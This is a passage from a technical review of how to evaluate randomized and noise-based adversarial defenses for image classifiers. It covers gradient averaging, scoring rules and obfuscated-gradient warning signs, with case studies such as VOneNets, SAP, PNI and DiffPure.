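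Averaging probabilities seems better suited to a network that classifies from one noisy pass, because the average probability of the correct label is closer to the share of draws that the network classifies correctly. It also matches networks that average their outputs before classifying. However, it works poorly when the network is very confident on every draw, because a small change in the picture hardly affects $p(\eta)$ when it is almost exactly 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Däubener and Fischer saw such confident predictions in two of their networks and also attacked the scores that these networks compute before converting them to probabilities.

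*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and its gradients over a chosen number of random transformations of the input. Each gradient comes from a separate pass, and their average generally differs from the gradient of the averaged prediction. Evaluators who use standard software therefore still have to choose between the two, and a careful evaluator would run the attack with each and report the lower accuracy.

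### Scoring a network that gives different answers

The same adversarial image can fool a noisy network on one pass and fail on the next, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining several answers into one score. The answers should come from random draws that the attack did not use. For example, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested each adversarial image on 1,000 new random transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used a rule that favors the defense, in which an attack succeeds only if the network is wrong 10 times out of 10.

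The choice of rule can completely change the result. The table gives the probability that an attacked picture counts as correctly classified, given the probability that the network classifies it correctly in a single pass.

| Scoring rule | Right on 90% of draws | Right on 60% of draws | Right on 10% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Correct if any of 10 draws is right | 100% | 99.99% | 65% |
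| Correct only if all 10 draws are right | 35% | 0.6% | 0% |

The first rule measures how the network performs when the attacker has one try. The middle rule makes a defense look strong, so a defense that still scores close to zero under it has clearly failed. The last rule suits an attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one error. For a VOneNet, which classifies an image in a single pass, the average over many single draws is the most natural measure.

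Careless scoring can also make a noisy network look weaker than it is, which cannot happen with a noise-free network. Suppose an attack stops and records a success as soon as the network makes a mistake. If the network gets an image wrong on 10% of noise draws, it will make at least one mistake in 20 steps about 88% of the time, even if the attack has no effect. The evaluator can avoid this by finishing the attack and then scoring the final image on new draws.

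### What experiments with sample size found

Däubener and Fischer varied $k$ from 1 to 100, and in some cases to 1,000, on networks with random weights, networks with Gaussian noise added to the picture, and networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. They tested small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell for every network as $k$ increased, under both single-step attacks and PGD with 100 steps. The 100 steps alone had therefore not averaged away all the noise.

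They also derived a condition for an attack to fail. For a network whose outputs are linear in the pixels, a perturbation δ does not change the answer from the correct class $y$ to another class $c$ if its length is less than

$$r_c = \frac{f_y(x) - f_c(x)}{\left\|\nabla_x (f_y(x) - f_c(x))\right\| \cos\alpha}$$

The numerator is the margin by which the correct class leads. The gradient in the denominator is computed with the noise draws that the network uses to answer, and α is the angle between the attack direction and the direction that reduces the margin fastest under those draws. If α is 90 degrees or more, an attack in that direction never succeeds. When the attacker averages more gradient samples, α gets smaller and so does the distance $r_c$.

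Däubener and Fischer argue that even with infinitely many samples the attacker cannot bring α to zero, because the network still answers from random draws, and that some protection therefore remains. But $r_c$ also depends on the length of the gradient. In the example where μ is a tenth of σ, the best attack direction is about 84 degrees away from the gradient of a single new draw, and that gradient is about ten times as long as the average gradient, so the two effects cancel. Däubener and Fischer's calculation shows that the average of the whole denominator of $r_c$ does not depend on the number of draws used to answer. An attacker with perfect averages therefore reduces the margin, on average, just as fast as if the network had no noise at test time. The noise still makes the margin vary from draw to draw, so some answers will be right and others wrong.

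This calculation also explains another of their results. Classifying with 100 passes instead of one barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 47.2% to 47.0% for one dropout network and from 44.7% to 48.0% for the network that changed most. Clean accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports the same pattern in a different kind of random defense.

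These results seem to conflict with the earlier example, in which a majority vote over 101 passes raised the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 98%. But voting matters only for pictures whose answer changes often from pass to pass, and the networks that Däubener and Fischer tested were not very noisy. In the four networks for which they report probabilities, the probability of the correct class had a standard deviation of only 0.015 to 0.047. The noise in a VOneNet's first stage is often larger than the response itself, so these results may not apply to VOneNets.

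### When averaging is not enough

Lee and Kim studied defenses that try to clean a picture before classifying it. The best known, DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Although this noise is unrelated to neurons, it also makes the attacker's gradients random, and the system is so large that computing even one gradient is difficult.

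DiffPure's designers saved memory with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving an equation numerically instead of storing every step. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the cleaning process. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8/255, with 200 PGD steps and 20 gradient samples per step. The defense always used 100 cleaning steps.

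| How the attacker computed each gradient | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Directly, through 4 cleaning steps | 62.9% |
| Directly, through 10 cleaning steps | 50.1% |
| Directly, through 20 cleaning steps | 46.8% |

The attacker averaged over 20 draws in every row, yet robust accuracy differed by almost 28 points across rows. Averaging reduces random errors, but it cannot correct a gradient that is wrong in the same way on every draw. Spiking networks have a similar problem because their surrogate gradients are approximations.

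Lee and Kim also compared PGD with AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that has a version for random networks. Both attacks used 20 draws, but DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD, though AutoAttack took 100 steps and PGD took 200. Su and Kempe found a gap in the same direction on a small VOneNet, which kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 9.5% under 20-step PGD. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence that a noisy network is robust.

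Lee and Kim kept $k$ at 20, so their results do not show whether more draws would have lowered accuracy further. *ADBM* (2024) later reported a stronger attack that reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.8%. It had been 71.3% in the original evaluation and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's test with a larger classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as the reasons such defenses are hard to evaluate. One of Lee and Kim's experiments would have taken almost ten days on a powerful graphics processor. But a slower attack does not make the defense more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that if the same perturbations defeat two defenses and one takes ten times as long to attack, its robustness has not increased.

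### Checking that the attack has converged

The practical test is to plot robust accuracy against $k$, increasing $k$ until the curve levels off. Because the random error falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, values such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 are more informative than 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If accuracy is still falling at the largest $k$, the accuracy measured there is only an upper bound on the network's robustness.

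A flat curve can mean either that the gradients are so consistent that one draw is enough, or that they are so noisy that even the largest $k$ in the plot gives almost random directions. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against another random defense, and took this as a sign that the single gradients were reliable. It also found no large change with up to 1,000 steps and 10 restarts.

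An evaluator can tell these cases apart by computing two averages from separate sets of draws and measuring the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 if the averages point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the example where μ is a tenth of σ, it would be 0.01 for $k = 1$, 0.09 for 10, 0.5 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. If the cosine is near zero, a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence of robustness.

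### Training gradients to disagree

Some defenses try to make averaging less effective. In *GradDiv*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) showed that attacks using averaged gradients do less damage when the gradients from different random draws point in more scattered directions. They added a training loss term that penalizes gradients for concentrating around one direction. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) had already proposed penalties that make a random-weight network's outputs vary with its inputs in more diverse ways, and reported better robustness without adversarial training.

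Whether this robustness is real depends on how training scatters the gradients. Training can make a pixel's gradients disagree by increasing their standard deviation $\sigma$, shrinking their mean $\mu$, or both. Increasing only $\sigma$ would obfuscate the gradients. The expected loss would be as steep as before and the adversarial examples would still be there, but the attacker would need more draws to find them, 100 times as many if $\sigma$ rose tenfold. If training shrinks $\mu$, the expected loss becomes flatter around the picture, and a small perturbation does less harm even when the attacker knows the average gradient exactly. This protection would be real, at least for perturbations small enough that $\mu$ stays small along the way.

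High robust accuracy at both $k = 1$ and $k = 20$ fits either mechanism. Only results at much larger $k$ can distinguish the two mechanisms, and the gradients of a network trained this way need the largest $k$. Däubener and Fischer's formula gives the same reason for caution, since a penalty that increases the angle α raises robust accuracy for any fixed number of samples, but part of the gain may vanish as the number grows.

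### Attackers who cannot compute gradients

Averaging also works for a black-box attacker, who sees only the network's scores. The attacker can estimate a gradient by moving the picture a small distance $h$ in a random direction, measuring how much the score changes, and dividing by $h$. Noise in the scores makes this estimate poor. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 and $h$ is also 0.01, the error in the estimated slope is about 1.4. Repeating each query 100 times and averaging reduces it to 0.14, so the attacker needs more queries, but the defense does not stop the attack.

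*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness of random defenses by proposing a deterministic defense, which has no noise to average away. It alters the returned probabilities to make the attacker's estimated gradient point away from the useful direction, while keeping the network's top answer the same. The classifier does not change, so a white-box attacker could ignore the altered scores and compute gradients from the original network.

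## Noise defenses that failed once gradients were averaged, and the tests that missed it

Researchers learned to distrust gradients in brain-inspired defenses before those defenses commonly used noise. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) drew on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites contain switch-like mechanisms, so a neuron can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly. A unit in an artificial network adds up far more, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

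### Saturated networks, a precedent without noise

Nayebi and Ganguli made their units behave like switches by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the total input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, $\phi_c$ is small when that input lies on a flat part of the unit's response curve, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then pushes most units to saturate, meaning they are close to fully on or fully off, so a small change to the input should hardly move them.

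Three saturated networks kept between 94.4% and 98.5% accuracy on handwritten digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25, without training on adversarial examples. Networks with the same designs kept at most 5.6% after ordinary training and between 81.7% and 91.0% after adversarial training. Nayebi and Ganguli also ran an iterative attack for 30 million steps and could not change some of a saturated network's answers.

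Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a simpler explanation in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. On a flat part of the response curve, the derivative is close to zero. The gradient at the pixels is a product of many such derivatives, and in a saturated network it becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. They trained their own saturated networks and found that 98.2% of the gradient values in one of them were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the pictures, the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM returned the original picture and the evaluation counted the attack as a failure.

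Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep response curves, where the gradient values were large enough to use, and tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. Its accuracy was 96.6% under ordinary FGSM and 1.7% under the corrected version. For a second network with a different type of unit, accuracy was 98.0% and 8.4%, respectively.

Brendel and Bethge acknowledged that, without the source code, they could not be certain about the original networks. They also tested only simple networks, while Nayebi and Ganguli's highest figure came from a convolutional one. Their result still shifted the burden of proof to Nayebi and Ganguli, because the same training penalty had produced the same apparent robustness in the simple networks, and one small change to the attack had removed it.

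### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues published stochastic activation pruning (SAP) in 2018. SAP randomly sets some units in every layer of a network to zero, with a probability that depends on the size of each unit's response, and scales up the remaining responses to compensate. It resembles neural noise in that the same picture produces different internal responses on every pass.

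Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP only with single-step gradient attacks. These attacks compute the gradient from one random draw and have no later steps to average out the errors.

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP iteratively, averaging the gradient over 10 random draws at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because SAP's scaling step sometimes divides by numbers close to zero. SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy at ε = 0.031 stayed below 10% even when they counted an image as correct if the network classified it correctly on any of ten passes.

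An ordinary network keeps about 1% accuracy at the smaller budget. SAP's other 8 points may be a small real benefit of pruning, or 10 draws may have been too few to remove them. At 8/255, SAP gave no protection.

### Eye movements and "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) started from the tiny involuntary movements that human eyes constantly make, which keep shifting the image of an object on the retina. The usual explanation is that these movements keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that they also make vision more robust.

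Their network processes four copies of each CIFAR picture together, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. Small extra classifiers predict the class from many of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class, so an attacker gains little by completely fooling one layer.

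Without adversarial training, the best version of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at ε = 8/255. The leading adversarially trained networks at the time kept 73.7% and 42.7%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients for networks with randomness. The 72% figure came from only 128 pictures, so its standard error is about four points. They also saw a sign of robustness in the changes that attacks produced, which people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was a cat.

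Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran two diagnostic checks before they built an attack. They plotted the loss around an image, and the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother but left a local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many draws also smoothed it, except for small spikes.

The other check tested the attack itself by replacing the network's last layer and retraining it so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original evaluation code found one for only 60% of the pictures.

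They then trained the defense with its published code and attacked 100 test images from each set in stages. The table gives the accuracy after each early stage. The changes are cumulative from row to row, starting from the 500-step attack.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
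| Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |

The random transformations explain only part of the failure. Taking many attack steps helped, probably because the steps average out some of the randomness, and EOT removed another 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Replacing CrossMax removed much more. Brendel and Bethge had used the same method seven years earlier, computing gradients on a better-behaved copy of the network and transferring the resulting attack to the real one.

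Zhang and colleagues then refined the images on the real network and restarted this stage several times. The first version of their paper reported final accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that these figures were wrong because each new round of the attack measured its budget from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The largest change grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 16/255 in the second and 24/255 in the third, and with 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected paper under a new title, with final accuracies of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

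The defense still failed after the correction, though by a different amount. It lost about four-fifths of its measured robustness on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on CIFAR-100. The remaining 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from random guessing, so some of the protection may be real.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, which combines answers from all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He does not say how many random draws this attack averaged, and a better attack could lower the figure. He also reports that some successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. If this were common, robust accuracy would understate how well the network matches human vision, but he showed the audience only two pictures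 and gave them a short list of possible answers.

### The five warning signs

Evaluators have a quicker way to look for trouble than building a new attack for every defense. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of result that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

1. A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative attack. An iterative attacker can do everything a one-step attacker can, so this result suggests that the iterative attack is stuck at a point where the local gradient leads nowhere useful.
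2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has and the weights as well. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace a picture with any other picture, so no classifier should survive.
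4. Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If one of them works, an adversarial example was there and the gradient attack missed it.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, so a flat curve suggests that the attack is not using its budget.

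Thermometer encoding, another defense from the 2018 study, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, which leaves the attacker without a usable derivative. After adversarial training, a network with this encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. This was a warning sign, because the white-box attack should be the stronger of the two. Athalye and colleagues then computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

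More recently, the unlimited-budget check has revealed problems in networks without noise. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 255/255, and treats this as evidence of misleading gradients. The 30-million-step attack by Nayebi and Ganguli fits the same pattern, because the image kept changing while its classification stayed the same. They interpreted this as robustness.

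With a noisy network, some of the 100,000 random tries will produce errors by chance, so the evaluator has to retest each apparent success on new noise draws.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that nevertheless treated the absence of all five signs as evidence that a random defense did not depend on obfuscated gradients.

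### Parametric noise injection passes the list and fails the attack

Popovic and colleagues tested that inference on parametric noise injection (PNI), a method that Rakin, He and Fan introduced in 2019. PNI adds noise to the weights of a network or to the outputs of its layers:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v_i$ is one weight or one output, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the values in the same group, and $\alpha_i$ sets the amount of noise and is learned along with the weights. PNI is always combined with adversarial training, so the fair comparison is with a network that had the same adversarial training but no noise.

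Rakin, He and Fan had reported that PNI showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them using 10-step PGD with five restarts. They then repeated the attack with 25 gradient samples per step. The table gives their results for training and testing at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, one gradient sample | PGD, 25 gradient samples |
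|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| Noise in weights, one $\alpha$ per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in weights, one $\alpha$ per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Noise in weights, one $\alpha$ per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise in outputs, one $\alpha$ per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Noise in outputs, one $\alpha$ per channel | 81.9% | 55.9% | 43.3% |

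Under ordinary PGD, the standard form of PNI appears to add almost 10 points of robustness. With averaged gradients, it is 6 points less robust than the network without noise. The other four versions show the same pattern, as do all five at ε = 2/255. Popovic and colleagues found a smaller effect in a transformer, a different type of network, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. PNI raised its accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 31.1% at ε = 4/255, and averaging 5 gradients cut that to 25.9%.

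The tests did not vary the number of samples, so the noisy networks' true robustness may be lower still. Averaging cannot lower the noise-free network's accuracy, because that network has no randomness. A stronger attack of another kind could still lower it, but the noise-free network faced the same number of steps and restarts as the noisy networks.

Noise may have made these networks less robust by weakening their adversarial training. If noise spoils the gradients that this training relies on, the network trains on weaker adversarial examples. It should then have higher clean accuracy and lower true robustness, as these networks did. Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

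The number of attack steps also affects how clearly the failure shows. With 25 gradient samples, the one-step FGSM attack left the version with one $\alpha$ per weight at 62.9% accuracy, slightly above the noise-free network's 61.7%. An evaluator who averaged gradients but took only one step would have concluded that this version helped a little.

### Why noise does not trigger the signs

Noise weakens a gradient attack without stopping it, so an iterative attack still beats a one-step attack, as expected, even when it falls far short of the maximum effect. In the earlier example, where a pixel's average gradient is a tenth as large as its random variation, one full-size step with one gradient sample achieved about 8% of the maximum effect, and an iterative attack with many small steps achieved about 26%.

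A defense with noisy gradients can avoid the other signs just as easily. In the example of a weighted sum over 150,000 pixel values with an average weight size of $m$, one noisy gradient step at ε = 1/255 shifts the sum by about $47m$. The best of 100,000 random perturbations would shift it by only about $7m$, so random search does not beat the gradient. The damage also rises with the budget. At ε = 255/255, one noisy step would shift the sum by about $6{,}000m$, even after allowing for pixels that hit the limits of the brightness range. That is more than the roughly $4{,}700m$ from a perfect attack at 8/255, so an attacker with an unlimited budget can succeed with very poor gradients.

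Comparing black-box and white-box attacks has a better chance of exposing vulnerability hidden by noise, because the black-box attacker can build examples on a noise-free network with clean gradients. But adversarial examples are usually much weaker against a network other than the one they were built on. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy against 7-step PGD was about 14 points higher when the examples came from a separately trained copy than in a white-box attack. Noise could therefore have hidden up to about 14 points of vulnerability in their network before the black-box attack looked stronger. In the PNI experiment, noise hid 16 points.

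If an evaluator sees one of the signs on the list, the attack probably needs repair, but a defense that shows none of them may therefore still depend on noisy gradients, and testing for this requires an attack that averages them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes a related criticism, that most checks give a yes-or-no answer and ignore how misleading the gradients are. It proposes graded measures that take little compute. These could help rank networks but would not replace a direct attack on a particular one.

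### What averaging can miss, and a test from 2025

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the standard checks but caution that it may not reveal every case. One example is randomized ensembles, which choose one of several networks at random for each picture. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that PGD with averaged gradients overstated the robustness of these ensembles, even with only two networks, where an attacker can compute the average exactly and more draws would not help. ARC, an attack designed for these ensembles, was much more effective. According to the paper's analysis, an attack that averages the networks' scores instead of their losses should have the same weakness as PGD with averaged gradients.

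Some randomized defenses fail even when the attacker doesn't average gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary PGD worked very well against randomized ensembles of normally trained networks with the same architecture, because one adversarial example fooled all of them. Ensembles of more diverse networks could resist PGD without gradient averaging (EOT).

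Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift a picture by a few pixels in every direction, run the network on each copy, undo the shifts in the internal responses and average the results. They argue that a perturbation affects each shifted copy differently, so its effects partly cancel. If the effects on $N$ copies were unrelated, their average would shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. An attacker who knows the shifts can look for a perturbation whose effects line up, which would weaken the cancellation. The paper includes a test against an attacker who knows all the transformations.

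The method uses a fixed set of shifts, so the attacker has no random draw to guess. In the hardest white-box test by Lao and colleagues, on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the attacker computed gradients through every pass, which gives the exact average that EOT would only estimate.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 48.2% | 46.4% |
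| With shifts, standard attack | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| With shifts, attack through every pass | 53.6% | 52.4% |

The informed attack reduced the apparent gain by about a third, to roughly 5 to 6 points. It also took eight times as long with 100 steps. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.8% with the shifts and 44.1% without them, but Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the informed attacker. The remaining gain is therefore plausible but smaller than the headline result, and it comes on top of adversarial training.

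## How much robustness simulated V1 noise keeps under averaged attacks

Dapello and colleagues tested VOneNets against averaged gradients in their first published evaluation, using the method that Athalye and colleagues had used to break stochastic activation pruning. Most of the noise defenses that were later broken had not faced this test in their first evaluations, so the VOneNet results are a better guide to real robustness than those for most noise defenses. However, the headline results cover only very small perturbations. Su and Kempe later tested the same V1 model at ε = 8/255, eight times the largest per-pixel budget in those results, and found little robustness left.

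### The 2020 attack

Dapello and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with PGD, generating new adversarial examples for each network and counting any wrong answer as a success. They computed gradients through the whole network, including the VOneBlock and its noise. Each attack took 64 steps, with a step size of 1/32 of the budget, and averaged 10 gradient samples per step.

The paper limits the perturbation in three ways, using the usual per-pixel limit, a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2), and a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (L1). Each has a small and a large budget, which gives six attacks, and the paper's "white-box accuracy" is the average over all six. The table gives the results for VOneResNet50, the version built from ResNet50.

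| Limit on the perturbation | Budget | PGD, one gradient sample | PGD, 10 gradient samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value | 1/1020 | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| Each pixel value | 1/255 | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| L2 | 0.15 | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| L2 | 0.6 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| L1 | 40 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| L1 | 160 | 42.2% | 40.4% |
| Average of the six | | 52.8% | 51.1% |

Averaging removed 6 points in the per-pixel attack at 1/255 and less than 2 points in each of the others. The per-pixel attack changes every pixel by a full step, even one whose gradient is tiny and mostly random, while the L1 and L2 attacks rescale the whole gradient and hardly change such a pixel. The per-pixel attack at 1/255 also allows the largest change overall. Shifting all 150,528 values of a picture by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.5, two and a half times the larger L2 budget.

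### What the headline figures compare

The main comparison is with an ordinary ResNet50 and with a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy, average of six attacks | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 22% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 84% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 71% |

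VOneResNet50 kept three times as much accuracy as ResNet50 and came within about a point of adversarial training, though it was not trained on adversarial examples. The V1 front end also made the other two networks Dapello and colleagues tested, AlexNet and CORnet-S, more robust. Most of the gain depends on the noise, since removing it from VOneResNet50 and retraining lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points.

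The near-tie with adversarial training depends heavily on the perturbation budgets. VOneResNet50 started 9 points higher on clean pictures but lost 21 points under attack, while the adversarially trained network lost 10, so the adversarially trained network would lead at larger budgets. At ε = 4/255, the budget used in adversarial training, VOneResNet50 was close to chance, which is 0.1% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Dapello and colleagues estimated that VOneResNet50 withstands perturbations about four times as large as ResNet50 does for the same accuracy. ResNet50 is nearly at chance by 1/255, so even with four times its tolerance, VOneResNet50 fails at the usual ImageNet budget.

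The weaker attacks also raise the average. ResNet50 scored close to zero on the three stronger attacks, so its 16.4% average comes almost entirely from the three weaker ones, where it must have averaged at most about 33%. VOneResNet50 averaged 64% on the weaker attacks and 38% on the stronger ones.

The abstract's claim that VOneNets beat the best existing defenses by 3 points is based on a mixture of adversarial attacks and common image corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. Adversarial training was 1.2 points ahead on the attacks, but VOneResNet50 led overall because it was 7.7 points ahead on the corrupted images.

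### The search for a stronger attack

In the main paper's two basic controls, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and it fell as the number of attack steps rose from 1 to 64, with little change after 32. These results suggest that the attack has no gross errors, but a network with noisy gradients can pass both checks, as parametric noise injection did.

Dapello and colleagues added more demanding attacks in a revised preprint posted in October 2020. At ε = 1/255, on 500 images, they tried step sizes from 1/32 to 1/2 of the budget and up to 128 gradient samples per step. The best step size was 1/8 of the budget, four times the one used for the headline figures. With that step size and 128 samples, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 26.0%. Most of the drop came within the first 16 samples. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by another half point, and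 5 to 10 random restarts did not lower it further. ResNet50 kept 0.8% accuracy.

The larger step probably helped because noise slows PGD down. If averaging gets the sign of a pixel's gradient right 60% of the time, the pixel makes about 13 more moves in the right direction than in the wrong one over 64 steps. With steps of 1/32 of the budget, those moves cover only about 40% of it, while steps of 1/8 easily reach the limit. A noise-free network would not have this problem, so the original step size made the VOneNet look slightly more robust than it was.

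This search is good evidence that noisy gradients don't fully explain VOneResNet50's robustness at 1/255. Its accuracy fell roughly 10 points between ordinary PGD and the best attack with 128 samples, but it was still 25 points ahead of ResNet50. With 500 images, the standard error is about 2 points, far too small to explain that lead. In the PNI experiments by Popovic and colleagues, by contrast, 25 samples were enough to push the noisy networks below the noise-free one.

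The curve leveled off, but probably not because the gradients were too noisy to average. Averaging over the first 10 samples had already lowered accuracy by 6 points, so it was finding a useful direction.

Dapello and colleagues set the noise to match V1 responses over 25 milliseconds, partly because shorter windows gave slightly better white-box accuracy. The noise level was therefore not fully independent of the attacks used to evaluate the model. But the differences between 25 and 200 milliseconds were small, so this choice can't account for much of the gain.

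### The same V1 model at 8/255

In a study first presented at a 2022 workshop, Su and Kempe tested whether a general-purpose wavelet transform could replace the V1 model. For comparison, they needed results for the V1 model at a standard attack budget. They used CIFAR-10 and a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each. For the V1 version, they replaced the first layer with the VOneBlock and kept the noise settings from the released code. They averaged results over three training runs of each network.

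Their PGD attack took 20 steps of 2/255 within ε = 8/255 and averaged 10 gradient samples per step. They also ran the one-step FGSM attack and the "rand" version of AutoAttack. For comparison, they adversarially trained the plain three-layer network and built a control in which a layer of fixed random filters replaced the V1 filters.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack "rand" |
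|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters with noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters without noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters with noise | 68.3% | 5.8% | 0.07% | 11.3% |
| Random filters without noise | 68.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD, noise raised the V1 network's accuracy from about 1% to 9.5%. Adversarial training reached 31.5% with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Su and Kempe call the V1 network's robustness slight but genuine.

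Even "slight but genuine" may overstate the robustness. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. A noise-free network can score far below that under attack, because the attacker pushes every picture toward a definite wrong answer. With a noisy network, a score of 9.5% might mean that about one picture in ten is always classified correctly, or that nearly every picture is classified correctly on about one noise draw in ten. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two very different kinds of robustness.

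The true figure is probably lower than 9.5%. The settings match those in the earlier worked example, where 10 samples per step achieved about 65% of the maximum effect, though the 65% is only illustrative because this VOneNet's gradients may be more or less noisy. But a search over step sizes and sample numbers cut the ImageNet VOneNet's accuracy by 3 points, and Su and Kempe report no such search for their VOneNet.

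They attribute the favorable 2020 comparison to budgets 1/16 of the standard size. That ratio is correct for the budget of 1/1020, since the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, but the larger budget of 1/255 was a quarter of the usual one. The two studies are consistent. In both, the V1 model with noise is clearly better than the same kind of network without protection, but it has lost most or all of its accuracy at the budget that adversarial training is designed for.

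### Why AutoAttack gave the noisy network a higher score

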